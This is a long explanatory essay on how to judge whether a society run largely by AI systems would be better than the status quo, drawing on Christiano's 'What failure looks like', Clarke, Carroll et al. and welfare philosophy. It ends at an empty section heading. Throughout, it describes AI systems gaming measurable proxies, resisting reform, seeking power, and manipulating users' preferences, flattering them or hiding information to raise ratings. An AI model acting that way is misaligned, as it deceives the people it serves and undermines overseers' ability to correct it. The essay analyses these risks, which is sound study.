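# Judging whether a society increasingly optimised by AI is better than the status quo

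## Where the question comes from

An AI-optimised society is one in which AI systems make or shape most decisions in firms, government and the media, each pursuing an objective that somebody gave it or that it learned in training. Whether such a society would be better than the status quo is partly an economic question about what happens to incomes and costs, and partly a philosophical one about what incomes are good for. The question came up among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. They worry that the usual statistics may look excellent even if life has not improved.

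### A police service with good figures

A hypothetical city hands its police service to AI systems. The systems decide where patrols go, which calls are answered first and which cases officers pursue, and the city rewards them for lowering the number of reported crimes. After two years that number has fallen by a third. Crime itself may have fallen by a third, or residents may have stopped reporting burglaries because doing so now takes forty minutes. Patrols may also have shifted towards offences that victims usually report and away from those that often go unnoticed, such as fraud against the very old. The mayor points to the figures, while some residents say the streets feel no safer. They can't settle the disagreement by looking at reported crime, because the city rewards the systems for lowering it.

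Police forces run by people have produced a similar puzzle. Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the Los Angeles Police Department, where from 1998 a complaint from the public was more likely to lead to investigation and discipline. Officers responded by disengaging, which they called "drive and wave", and the ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% by 2002. Oversight loosened late that year, and by 2006 the ratio had fully recovered. Narcotics arrests, which often depend on an officer seeing the offence, fell by 44% between 1998 and 2001, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Officers who stay in their cars give people little to complain about, so a city that judged its police by complaints alone might have mistaken disengagement for good service.

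### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagined a whole society in this condition. *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes two ways things could go wrong if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Part II is about AI systems that seek power for themselves. Part I, "You get what you measure", does not depend on such systems, and it is the part where informed people could disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

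The argument starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would sway him. If they instead want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the kind of society he wants, trial and error is not much use, because they can't quickly tell whether they have succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it would help. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well, and between making people wealthy on paper and giving them real control over resources.

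Institutions already lean towards goals they can measure. On his account, machine learning strengthens this tendency, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, which only works if there is a score. Firms and governments that pursue measurable goals then gain more from machine learning than those that don't, and they tend to grow at the others' expense.

Tobias Baumann, commenting under the post, asked why advanced AI should make any of this worse, since people and companies also chase what is easy to measure, and a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue goals that resist measurement. Christiano replied that much of machine learning does consist of trying things and doing more of what works, but he conceded that the bias towards measurable goals is not a necessary feature of AI. A developer can train a system to follow instructions in plain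 language instead of training it on crime figures, and the system may then learn to do what the instruction means. It may also learn to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly, which is another easily measured goal. For most of training, both produce the same behaviour, so the developer cannot tell from good results which one the system has learnt.

If the bias does persist, problems develop slowly. People build proxies for what they care about, and these work well at first. For example, AI-run companies initially deliver things that customers want, and profit is a fair measure of how well they do it. Later, the easiest ways to profit are manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice, improve the measure and ban the worst tricks. In the invented city, an auditor shortens the crime-report form and adds a telephone survey. Such fixes are familiar and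 often work.

But patching takes reasoning, and as the whole system becomes more complicated, the job gets too hard for people to do directly, so they hand it over to trial and error as well. That process needs its own score, such as the number of scandals per year, so the repair work is also optimised for an easily measured goal, though one level up and possibly over a longer period. In the last stage, attempts at large-scale reform meet the combined resistance of millions of systems, each optimising something simple. Human values become one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

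### What people would see

Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone badly wrong. Many ordinary people would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and populist movements might push hard for reform without knowing what to reform. A country that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. It would also look poorer, because AI systems elsewhere would be achieving measurable goals that include looking prosperous.

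He expects "genuine ambiguity" among the well informed, for two reasons. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the forces taking control away from them would resemble things they had lived with for generations, such as companies lobbying against the public interest or agents who serve themselves instead of the people who hired them. A sensible person could therefore ask whether the long-term purposes implicit in what the AI systems do are so much worse than those of a public company's shareholders or of corrupt officials.

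This question is fair, but it sets a low standard, because a society could meet it and still be heading towards a future that hardly any of its members would choose. It also compares AI systems with human institutions at their worst, while a critic might prefer to compare them with a well-run civil service. This choice of comparison could explain much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, even before either side looks at any evidence.

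The scenario describes what happens if intent alignment stays unsolved, but Christiano wrote in the comments that in his median outcome people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also called Part I misleading about time, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technology accelerated enormously. The ambiguous period might therefore look very brief to an onlooker. For example, he wrote that if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy output) by 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

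Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought the middle ground was unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as that from click-maximising social media, while people who could no longer undo such damage would go on to lose nearly everything else. If he is right, the question will be settled fairly soon, one way or the other, but anyone who has to decide before then will have less time to do so.

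### Why the ambiguity matters in itself

A year and a half later, Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asked a question the original post had left open, which was why nobody would stop this if at least some people could see it going badly. He proposed five mechanisms, including competitive pressure, growing dependence on the systems, and ambiguity about whether the situation is bad. Stopping would take collective action, which needs a fair amount of agreement that there is a problem and that it is serious, so honest disagreement about this is one of the reasons the situation continues.

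One side of the argument would also be easier to make. Clarke credits Shahar Avin, who works on risks from AI, with the observation that it is easier to argue about things that have clear measures. Those who think the world is fine can cite GDP, health statistics and reported life satisfaction, all rising because AI systems are optimising them. Those who think something has gone wrong may have only a feeling that the world is not as good as it could be. People also have this feeling when nothing much is wrong, so it is weak evidence, but good statistics are weak evidence too when AI systems are optimising them.

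Clarke's example is capitalism. Economic growth harms people who never agreed to it, most familiarly through pollution, but it also funds technology that might one day remove those harms. Two economists can accept every figure about the past two centuries and still disagree about whether the technology will arrive before the harms become catastrophic, because the outcome is still unknown. Capitalism continues in the meantime, but this is not evidence that the optimist is right, since unresolved disagreement would keep a harmful system in place about as well as a beneficial one.

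Clarke finds the same mechanism in two historical episodes. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to climate change until the 1990s, which probably delayed the response. And when the British came to New Zealand, trade at first made the Māori better off in absolute economic terms. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers, but by 1872 the Māori had lost much of their say in the country's future to the British. Someone who had judged the arrangement by its early gains would have judged it wrongly. Still, Clarke picked these cases because they turned out badly. He calls his historical evidence "far from decisive" and suggests looking for episodes in which the mechanisms failed to take hold. Until someone does, the examples show that ambiguity can protect a harmful change but are little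 evidence of how often it does.

Things can improve even when the measure of them is corrupted. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' promotion and pay. American cities did become much safer at first, but then officers began to under-report crime. In one year, he writes, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. If both figures are accurate and measured from the same starting point, crime had fallen a great deal, but there were three crimes for every one in the official count. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure to hit the numbers still left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, because other successful initiatives began at the same time and may explain the improvement.

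Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a related point in the comments. Clarke had given predictive policing software that is biased against people of colour as an example of a harmful proxy, but Shah was not sure that it was one. He asked whether people, on reflection, would choose biased human beings with more crime at higher cost over a biased algorithm with less crime at lower cost. Clarke granted that they sometimes might not, but added that the assessment should include the chance that using the algorithm now makes it, or others like it, harder to remove later.

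### The terms

These disputes are easier to follow with a few words pinned down.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure, such as reported crime for safety. A *target* is a quantity that somebody rewards a system for raising or lowering. Clarke imagines an AI police service whose target is the number of complaints it receives by the end of the day, and which might therefore give better protection to people who do not complain. An *indicator* is a quantity that observers use to judge how well things are going, such as the share of residents who say in a survey that they were robbed last year. The same number can be all three, as reported crime is in the invented city, which is why the mayor's figures persuade few of the doubters.

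An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision or transaction causing it. If the new patrols push drug dealing from the city into the next town, the town bears an externality, which is *unpriced* as long as nobody pays for it.

A *baseline* is the specific state or path against which someone judges a change to be better or worse. One possible baseline is the city's old police force in its final year. Another is the same force two years later, with the budget and training it would have had by then, and using it may lead to a different verdict. *Status quo* can mean either, so anyone who uses the phrase has to say which they mean.

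*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that nobody can reverse, or that could be reversed only by causing more harm than anyone will accept. Suppose the city has closed its police academy and its experienced detectives have retired. The council can still vote to switch off the AI systems, but the city would then have no police.

### The choices an assessor has to make

Anyone who sets out to judge an AI-optimised society has to decide:

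1. what to compare it with, whether today's condition, the path society would otherwise follow, or something else;
2. what counts as better, and for whom;
3. how far to trust a measure once powerful systems are optimising it;
4. which checks could tell a real gain from one that exists only in the figures;
5. how to count the costs that have no price;
6. what to learn from capitalism, which has a long record of real enrichment and real damage;
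7. how much of that lesson carries over to AI;
8. how much weight to give to people's loss of influence over the long run, above all where they could not win it back;
9. how firm a verdict the evidence will bear.

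## Choosing what the AI-optimised society is compared with

In an invented economy, income per head is 100 today. If the country adopts AI slowly, income grows at 2% a year and reaches 181 after 30 years (100 × 1.02^30). If it lets AI systems make or shape most decisions, income grows at 5% a year and reaches 432 (100 × 1.05^30). These figures don't yet account for who receives the income or what damage the growth does.

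An enthusiast can say that the AI path makes people more than four times as rich as they are today. A sceptic can answer that people would have become nearly twice as rich without it, so AI accounts for only 251 of the 332 they gained. Someone else may accept both figures but object that the country could have had the same machines without giving up so much control to them. All three could be right, because each compares the AI path with something different.

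### Three baselines

To compare the AI path with *today's condition* is to ask whether life has improved. This is the easiest comparison because the figures for today already exist. It also suits anyone defending a record, such as the mayor with the falling crime figures. But anyone who uses it credits AI with every change over 30 years, including changes that would have happened without AI.

The *slower path* is the one society would follow with later or more limited use of AI. Comparing the AI-optimised society with it shows what difference AI makes, which is what an economist evaluating a policy normally wants to know. It is also the right comparison for a government deciding whether to adopt AI, because the government cannot keep society as it is in 2026. If society takes the AI path, nobody will observe the slower one, so the 2% in the example is an assumption, and any real estimate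 would be too.

These two baselines can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose firms in the invented economy hand pricing and lending to AI systems optimised for quarterly profit, several large failures follow, and growth averages 1% a year. After 30 years, income per head has risen from 100 to 135. People will notice that gain, and a government could win several elections on it, but they won't notice that income per head is 46 lower than it would have been on the slower path.

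The remaining baseline is the *best achievable use* of the same technology. Reformers and people who think mainly about the very long run tend to use it to ask whether society is making good use of what it has. A country could reach 432, beating both today and the slower path, and still do badly by this standard if it could have got there without closing its police academy. Its weakness is that anyone can imagine something better, so a critic who relies on it should say who would have to do what, and at what cost. Keeping an academy open is a fair standard because its cost is known, but cooperation between governments becomes one only when someone explains why they would cooperate.

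Clarke uses all three comparisons, without naming them, when he asks how bad Christiano's scenario would be. He considers a world in which human values are only one force among many and people can use only 1% of the "cosmic endowment", roughly the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could one day reach. He thinks Christiano had something like this in mind. That world would be better than today's, but compared with the best achievable future it would lose 99% of the available resources. Clarke also compares cities that use CompStat, the police statistics system, with the same cities without it. He compares the pressure on academics to "publish or perish" with whatever might replace it, and judges the pressure plausibly net positive, partly because no clearly better system is in view.

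The slower path also needs a fuller description than it usually gets. A country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals economically and militarily, as Christiano expected, which makes its position different from that of countries that all slow down together. A slower society can also speed up later. In the invented example, it reaches 181 in year 30, a level the AI path passes shortly after year 12, so it is about 18 years behind. If it then adopts AI and also grows at 5%, it stays 18 years behind. For a society that keeps this option, caution causes a delay but lets it see how the AI path went elsewhere before following.

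### How much AI systems decide already

Even the status quo is hard to pin down, because AI use is rising and varies by sector and firm size. In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that the share of all businesses reached 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average over six surveys was 40.7%, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* by the software developer Willison (2026), which uses the Bureau's release of 22 October.

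Older figures from the survey are much lower, partly because the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function. Firms seem to know their own plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June matched this. Accuracy over six months doesn't help much in forecasting a slower path over 30 years.

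The question also doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks, so a bakery that asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter counts the same as a bank that uses AI to decide every loan application.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Of the firms that used it, 57% did so in three or fewer functions and 66% used it only to augment people's tasks. AI had led to job cuts in 2% of firms. People still seem to be mostly in charge, though 45% of the adopting firms used AI in strategy and business development, where a suggestion can matter a good deal even if a person approves it.

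A business can use AI without depending on it much. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026. It found that 86% said they used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). People who join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner, so the 86% is a poor guide to American business as a whole, and the gap between the two figures is more informative.

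Companies that build AI also report how much of their own work it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes most of its code. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it concerns who wrote the code, not who made the decisions. It covers code from an engineer who specifies a feature, reads the result and rejects half of it, and also code from one who accepts 300 lines unread and so leaves the decisions to Claude.

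None of these figures measures who decides. An assessor would want to know who chose the system's objective, how often people overrule it, and what happens to them when they do. A loan officer, for example, might accept the software's recommendation 99 times in 100. Formally, the software would only be augmenting her work. A survey of AI use would record the same answer whether she accepted the recommendations because they were excellent or because she had stopped reading the files.

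### The status quo has faults too

Rohin Shah asked whether people would really choose biased police officers and more crime over a biased algorithm and less crime. His question is a useful corrective to critics of AI who compare it with an imagined institution whose staff are careful and unprejudiced. He said that he knew very little about the scale of the bias and that the answer might be obvious to someone who had studied it. But he was right to insist on comparing the algorithm with police officers, who would still be biased without it.

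Shah asked his readers to imagine that they had dictatorial power and could consider long-term effects. A dictator who came to regret the algorithm could switch it off, but a city council might not manage to, so Clarke wanted to count the chance that the algorithm would become entrenched or set a precedent. Shah's question is therefore mainly whether the algorithm is better than the officers, while Clarke's reply is about whether adopting it is better than waiting.

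Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the council values the algorithm at 10 points a year more than the human force, and expects a fairer system, worth 25 points a year more than the human force, to become available in five years. Over 20 years, adopting the algorithm now gains 50 points before the fairer system arrives. If the city then can't get rid of the algorithm, it loses 15 points a year for the remaining 15 years, or 225 in all. Adopting now is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 22%. Clarke would probably want a lower threshold, because he thinks a precedent could do more harm later, when the systems are more capable. He also says that entrenchment is hard to quantify, and a council probably wouldn't know whether its own chance of getting stuck was nearer 5% or 50%.

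It also matters whether the AI replaces a person or a whole institution. Shah thought machine-learning systems were far easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing a person with such a system need not make decisions more obscure. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because one can ask the editor. Shah conceded that a single system replacing an entire institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. An AI officer may therefore compare well with an average human officer even if an AI police service compares badly with a human one whose members can testify against each other.

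### The reversal test

People may also favour the present simply because it is the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep their service, such as having already bought a generator, but it would be odd if both groups had happened to receive the service that suited them.

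Bostrom and Ord call an unjustified preference for the current state of affairs "status quo bias", and they use the reversal test to detect it. They applied the test to proposals to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering, but it works for any quantity that can go up or down, such as the share of a city's decisions that AI systems make.

Suppose a councillor thinks it would be bad to increase that share. The test is to ask her whether it would be good to reduce it, for instance by taking away the software that flags suspicious scans at the hospital. If she says yes, her view is consistent and passes the test. If she says no, her view implies that the present share is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small move in either direction would make things worse. That is possible, but most values of most quantities are not local optima, so she needs to explain why this one is. If she can't,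 there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Anyone defending the present level of AI use as the best one would have some difficulty, because nobody chose it for that reason. It results from budgets, sales calls and what the software could do at the time. It is probably still changing too. The proportion of American businesses using AI rose between November 2025 and the following October, so it can't have been just right on both dates.

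The test is much weaker against someone who objects to an AI-optimised society as a whole. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive about large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The councillor could say that the city should delegate somewhat more than it does today but stop long before AI systems make most of its decisions, and the test gives no reason to reject that position. Delegation also has to be judged task by task, because knowing the right amount for reading scans would do little to help her find the right amount for sentencing. Steve Clarke (not the Clarke quoted earlier) argues more generally in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

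### Reasons for staying put

One can pass the test by appealing to *transition costs*. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it would gain. Bostrom and Ord reply that people tend to exaggerate these costs, which arise once, while the benefits continue. This is a good reply when the benefits are large. In the invented economy, the AI path is worth an extra 251 per head in year 30 alone, which would pay for a lot of retraining.

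Bostrom and Ord's second test is meant to take these costs into account. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offset it with a safe therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if so, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even without the poison. They call this the double reversal test, because it sets two meanings of "status quo" against each other: the present level of something, and what happens if nobody intervenes.

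In a version for AI, an epidemic leaves a hypothetical hospital short of radiologists, so it brings in AI to read scans and keep waiting times from rising. Three years later the radiologists return, and nobody wants to switch the AI off. The test implies that the hospital should have adopted the AI even without an epidemic. But by then the hospital may have stopped training junior radiologists and given its reading rooms to another department. Its staff might want to keep the AI because it is good, or because they can no longer do without it. Refusing to go back may therefore be evidence of lock-in, whereas in the water story it is good evidence of benefit because the therapy creates no such dependence. It would be fairer to ask whether the hospital would keep the AI if it still had a full department of trained radiologists.

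*Risk* is another reason to avoid change. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone does not favour the status quo, because a change may turn out much better than anyone expected. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence, unable to foresee literature or humour. Risk counts against a change only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, and a change that creates new dangers may also reduce old ones, such as pandemics. If AI is adopted more slowly, people go on dying of diseases that faster research might have cured, and anyone who recommends the slower path has to count those deaths. But the possible losses and gains may differ in how long they last. In the invented example, a society that waits adopts AI 18 years late, while one that adopts it and permanently loses control can never correct the mistake. An expected-value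 calculation can include this difference, but only if someone estimates how likely permanent loss is instead of relying on vague unease about new technology.

The last objection is that some existing things deserve to be kept because they exist. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with something of equal or greater value. In the Bible, Job loses his children and God later gives him ten more, but it would be grotesque to tell him that the new children make up for the ones he lost. If Cohen is right, a preference for the status quo can sometimes be fully rational. According to Ralf Bader's review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen had three grounds for the principle: a thing's value to people who have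 a relationship with it, its value as the particular thing it is, and the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping them. Philosophers still disagree about how to state the principle. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions and finds problems with two of them.

The principle protects only what is valuable, so it gives no reason to keep arrangements that are unjust or merely arbitrary. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right without expense or confusion, and he does not think Parliament has a reason to refuse simply because the British drive on the left now. Even where the principle applies, other reasons can outweigh it, and Nebel calls it only a partial rescue for opponents of enhancement. Trial by jury might be worth keeping even if AI judges were slightly more accurate. But if juries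 convicted ten innocent people for every one that the AI convicted, keeping them would take a very strong attachment to juries.

The principle also does not clearly favour either path. Local newspapers can go bankrupt on the slower path too, and a country with an income of 432 could more easily afford to subsidise them. Someone who wants to save them therefore has a reason to protect them on either path, but has a reason to prefer the slower path only if they are more likely to survive on it.

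## Deciding what counts as better, and for whom

Two people can compare the AI path with the same slower path, accept the same forecasts and still disagree, because they mean different things by "better". An income of 432 is useful only for what it does for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* says that philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what merely helps them get it. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists of, so an AI-optimised society might do very well by one account and badly by another.

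The usual division of accounts of well-being comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. A hedonist thinks the best life is the happiest. A desire theorist thinks it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. An objective list theorist thinks that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

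### What each standard would measure

A hedonist needs to know how people feel from moment to moment, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. Suppose the city that handed over its police also gives residents an app that asks about their mood, and rewards an AI system for raising the average. The system might make their evenings more pleasant. It could also raise the average without making anyone feel better, by learning that people answer more cheerfully on Friday afternoons and sending most of its questions then. A harder case is entertainment so absorbing that people do feel better but hardly see one another. A hedonist has to count this as a gain while the pleasure lasts, and anyone who refuses to is probably using a different standard.

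A desire theorist would look mostly at people's choices, such as what they buy, watch and vote for. Life satisfaction surveys may also be relevant. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that the view of wellbeing as life satisfaction is indistinguishable from a theory about what people want for their lives as a whole. A nurse on exhausting shifts may have many bad hours and still want no other life, so she would score low on mood and high on satisfaction. AI systems could inflate these measures by making subscriptions tedious to cancel, which an auditor could discover quite easily. They could also lower people's expectations, which would be harder to detect because people would still be answering surveys sincerely.

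An objective list requires data on health, literacy and friendship, and on whether people can change jobs or vote out a government. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum emphasise *capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. AI could raise these figures too without improving what they are meant to measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a teaching system that maximises pupils' engagement and satisfaction by giving them answers when they ought to be struggling with the problem. If the pupils also sat their exams with the system's help, their grades would rise while their ability fell. Similarly, a right of appeal to a human official would count in a society's favour on a list of capabilities, but it would give people little protection if the official approved whatever the software recommended.

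The usual complaint about lists of what makes a life go well is that whoever writes them may tell others their lives are going well when those people disagree. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, tries to reduce this danger by putting people's agency on the list. On this theory, the value of an AI system is how much it changes people's lasting capability to flourish, relative to a credible baseline. Gains in one respect cannot make up for pushing anyone below certain floors, so more entertainment, for example, does not compensate for coercion. The floors cover basic health and security, freedom from manipulation, severe harm to minorities and damage to the planet.

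Ruan illustrates the theory with two imaginary firms that install identical AI systems, halve the human hours needed for each unit of output and raise their profits. One dismisses staff quickly and passes the gains to shareholders, while the other shortens the working week, shares profits and lets staff contest automated decisions. The firms would score about equally on productivity and profit but differ on almost any list of capabilities. Ruan deliberately offers no formula, and says the weights and floors need democratic and professional justification. Two city councils could therefore both apply the theory properly to the same AI police service and reach different verdicts. That seems acceptable because the theory is open about where judgement enters, but it also means the theory cannot settle a dispute between people who want different floors.

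### Wants that adjust to circumstances

A desire theorist can avoid the argument about lists by letting people decide what is good for them. This works less well when people's desires depend on what they can get. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If desires were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do him no harm, since he no longer wants them.

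Sen also noticed that people's sense of what is feasible affects what they dare to want. He worried that people in severe deprivation may learn to be content with very little and so appear better off in a survey than they are. Elster's notion concerns only how a preference came about and includes no objective standard of wellbeing. Someone who follows Sen would also look at how the person is living.

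These approaches can disagree about a translator who loses her work to AI and comes to believe that she never much liked it. Elster's account gives a reason to distrust her belief, because she may have talked herself into it. But judged by a list of capabilities, her life may have improved if she is healthy, has plenty of money and could retrain. Not all adjustment is a mistake. A fox who lost interest in grapes would believe nothing false about them, and a man of 40 who stops wanting to play professional football is probably right to do so.

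### When AI systems do the adjusting

An AI system may have an incentive to change what people want. Clarke cites a claim by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that algorithms rewarded for clicks learn to make people more predictable, often by making their politics more extreme, because predictable people are easier to supply with things they will click. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually moves its users towards wants that are commercially or politically valuable. When the system later served those wants, it would seem to be simply obeying its users. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

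Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows for anyone who judges an AI system by people's preferences. In their model, a person in mental state θ gives the AI's action at step t a score of R_θ(t). When θ changes, so does the score for the same action. An assessor who wants a total over time therefore has to choose which θ to use:

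- the person's state at the start, which means judging by old wants;
- the state at the end, which means judging by new wants;
- the state at each moment, which means judging each day by that day's wants.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob currently scores being shown this material at −100, so under his current preferences the system should never show it to him. Once converted, he would score it at +100, and the system should then always have shown it. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him, and planning further ahead strengthens its reason to do so. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a person who moves to the second cannot return to the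 first. If the new preferences would yield a higher average score than the best achievable under the old ones, a system that scores in this way and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change the person's preferences.

Shorter planning is only a partial remedy, because some influence brings immediate rewards. Clickbait gets the first click but later erodes readers' trust in the website, so in that case a system that plans further ahead behaves better.

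Using Bob's old wants as the standard works only if he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers it will convert him again. Similarly, AI systems built around what people wanted in 1950 would have preserved some of the bad opinions of that time. Satisfying old wants can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, leaving the later Derek 10 points worse off per step.

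In an invented example, the residents of a town can spend their evenings with friends or with an AI companion. They would choose friends on the slower path, but most come to choose the companion on the AI path. The companion gradually increases its own appeal and reduces that of friends.

| How residents score an evening | With friends | With the AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| By the wants they have today | 10 | 4 |
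| By the wants they have after ten years on the AI path | 3 | 9 |

The slower path beats the AI path by 10 to 4 when judged by the wants people had before they met the AI companion, but loses by 9 to 3 when judged by the wants they have afterwards. If the assessor judges each path by the wants of the people living on it, the slower path wins by 10 to 9, but a slightly more persuasive companion would put the AI path ahead. The companion's owner could therefore raise the town's score by making the companion more persuasive, without making the evenings any better by the standards of people who had not yet met it.

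### Wants that people endorse on reflection

Many people would judge a change by whether the residents approve of it once they have thought about it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this a requirement for AI systems, which it calls reflective endorsement. Looking back from the end of some period, the person should support what happened. The paper notes that the answer depends on when the period ends. Residents might be delighted after one year, regretful after five and content again after twenty, when they can hardly remember the alternative.

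A worse difficulty is that people looking back from the end are again judging by their new wants. Bob the conspiracy theorist would be grateful to the system that made him one. Carroll and colleagues describe judging by final wants as "carte blanche" for influence. They add that the standard way of training chatbots resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it, and a chatbot can raise its rating by flattering them or hiding information. So reflection needs further conditions to be useful as a standard. The residents would need to know how the companion had changed them, and they might need a few months away from it before they answered.

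Even then, somebody has to decide which changes of mind to respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) calls some changes "legitimate", such as a later judgement that reflects a person's well-formed preferences, and allows an AI system to ignore others, such as a judgement made without considering all the information. This distinction may be hard to apply to the companion, since ten years of pleasant evenings give people some information about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes using AI dialogues to help people reflect. It relies on evidence that preferences in new situations often form only through reflection, so people may not yet have a settled opinion for a survey to record. The AI interviewer could steer people's answers, which an assessor could check for by comparing them with answers given to a human interviewer.

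Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing among past, present and future wants, and found that each either encouraged influence that people might object to or made the system too cautious. The most cautious of the eight accepts an AI system's behaviour only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the system not existing. This protects the present Bob, but it also gives a veto to the conspiracy theorist he might become, so the only acceptable system in his case is one that does nothing. Applied to a whole society, it would rule out most changes of any importance, including many on the slower path.

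Their examples are deliberately simple, and they show that a standard can fail but not how often it would. They also point out that the story can change while every number stays the same. If the conspiracy material is replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates and an adult is glad to have had, most people's sympathies switch to the later self. No formula based on the scores can distinguish these cases, because the scores are identical. The cases differ in whether the person knew about the change, could refuse it and could still turn back.

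This matters particularly to economists because of their best-known general argument for markets, the first welfare theorem, which shows that under certain conditions competitive markets reach a state in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), which re-examines the theorem for an economy with advanced AI, points out that the classical version attributes preferences to humans and treats machines as tools. The theorem measures gains and losses by whatever preferences people have, so the companion could satisfy it perfectly. A second paper, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), on the second welfare theorem, names the harm this measure misses, which is unpriced in the invented town. A "manipulation externality" arises when one agent strategically alters how another forms preferences, and so changes which of the affordable options the other prefers.

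Ruan concludes that engagement should never be the only measure of welfare for an AI system that adapts to its users. The more a system can influence what people want, the less their use of it proves about their welfare, and the more an assessor needs other evidence, such as separate measures of wellbeing and whether they have a real chance to leave. High user ratings of AI conversations have the same weakness. But if people can easily leave, know what the system is doing and still come back every evening, that is some evidence that they like it.

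An assessor can also ask whether the old, new and reflective wants lead to the same verdict. They probably would for a cure for a painful disease. Where the verdicts differ, as in the town, the assessor should report each one separately, which is possible only if somebody recorded the old wants before they changed.

### How the gains are shared

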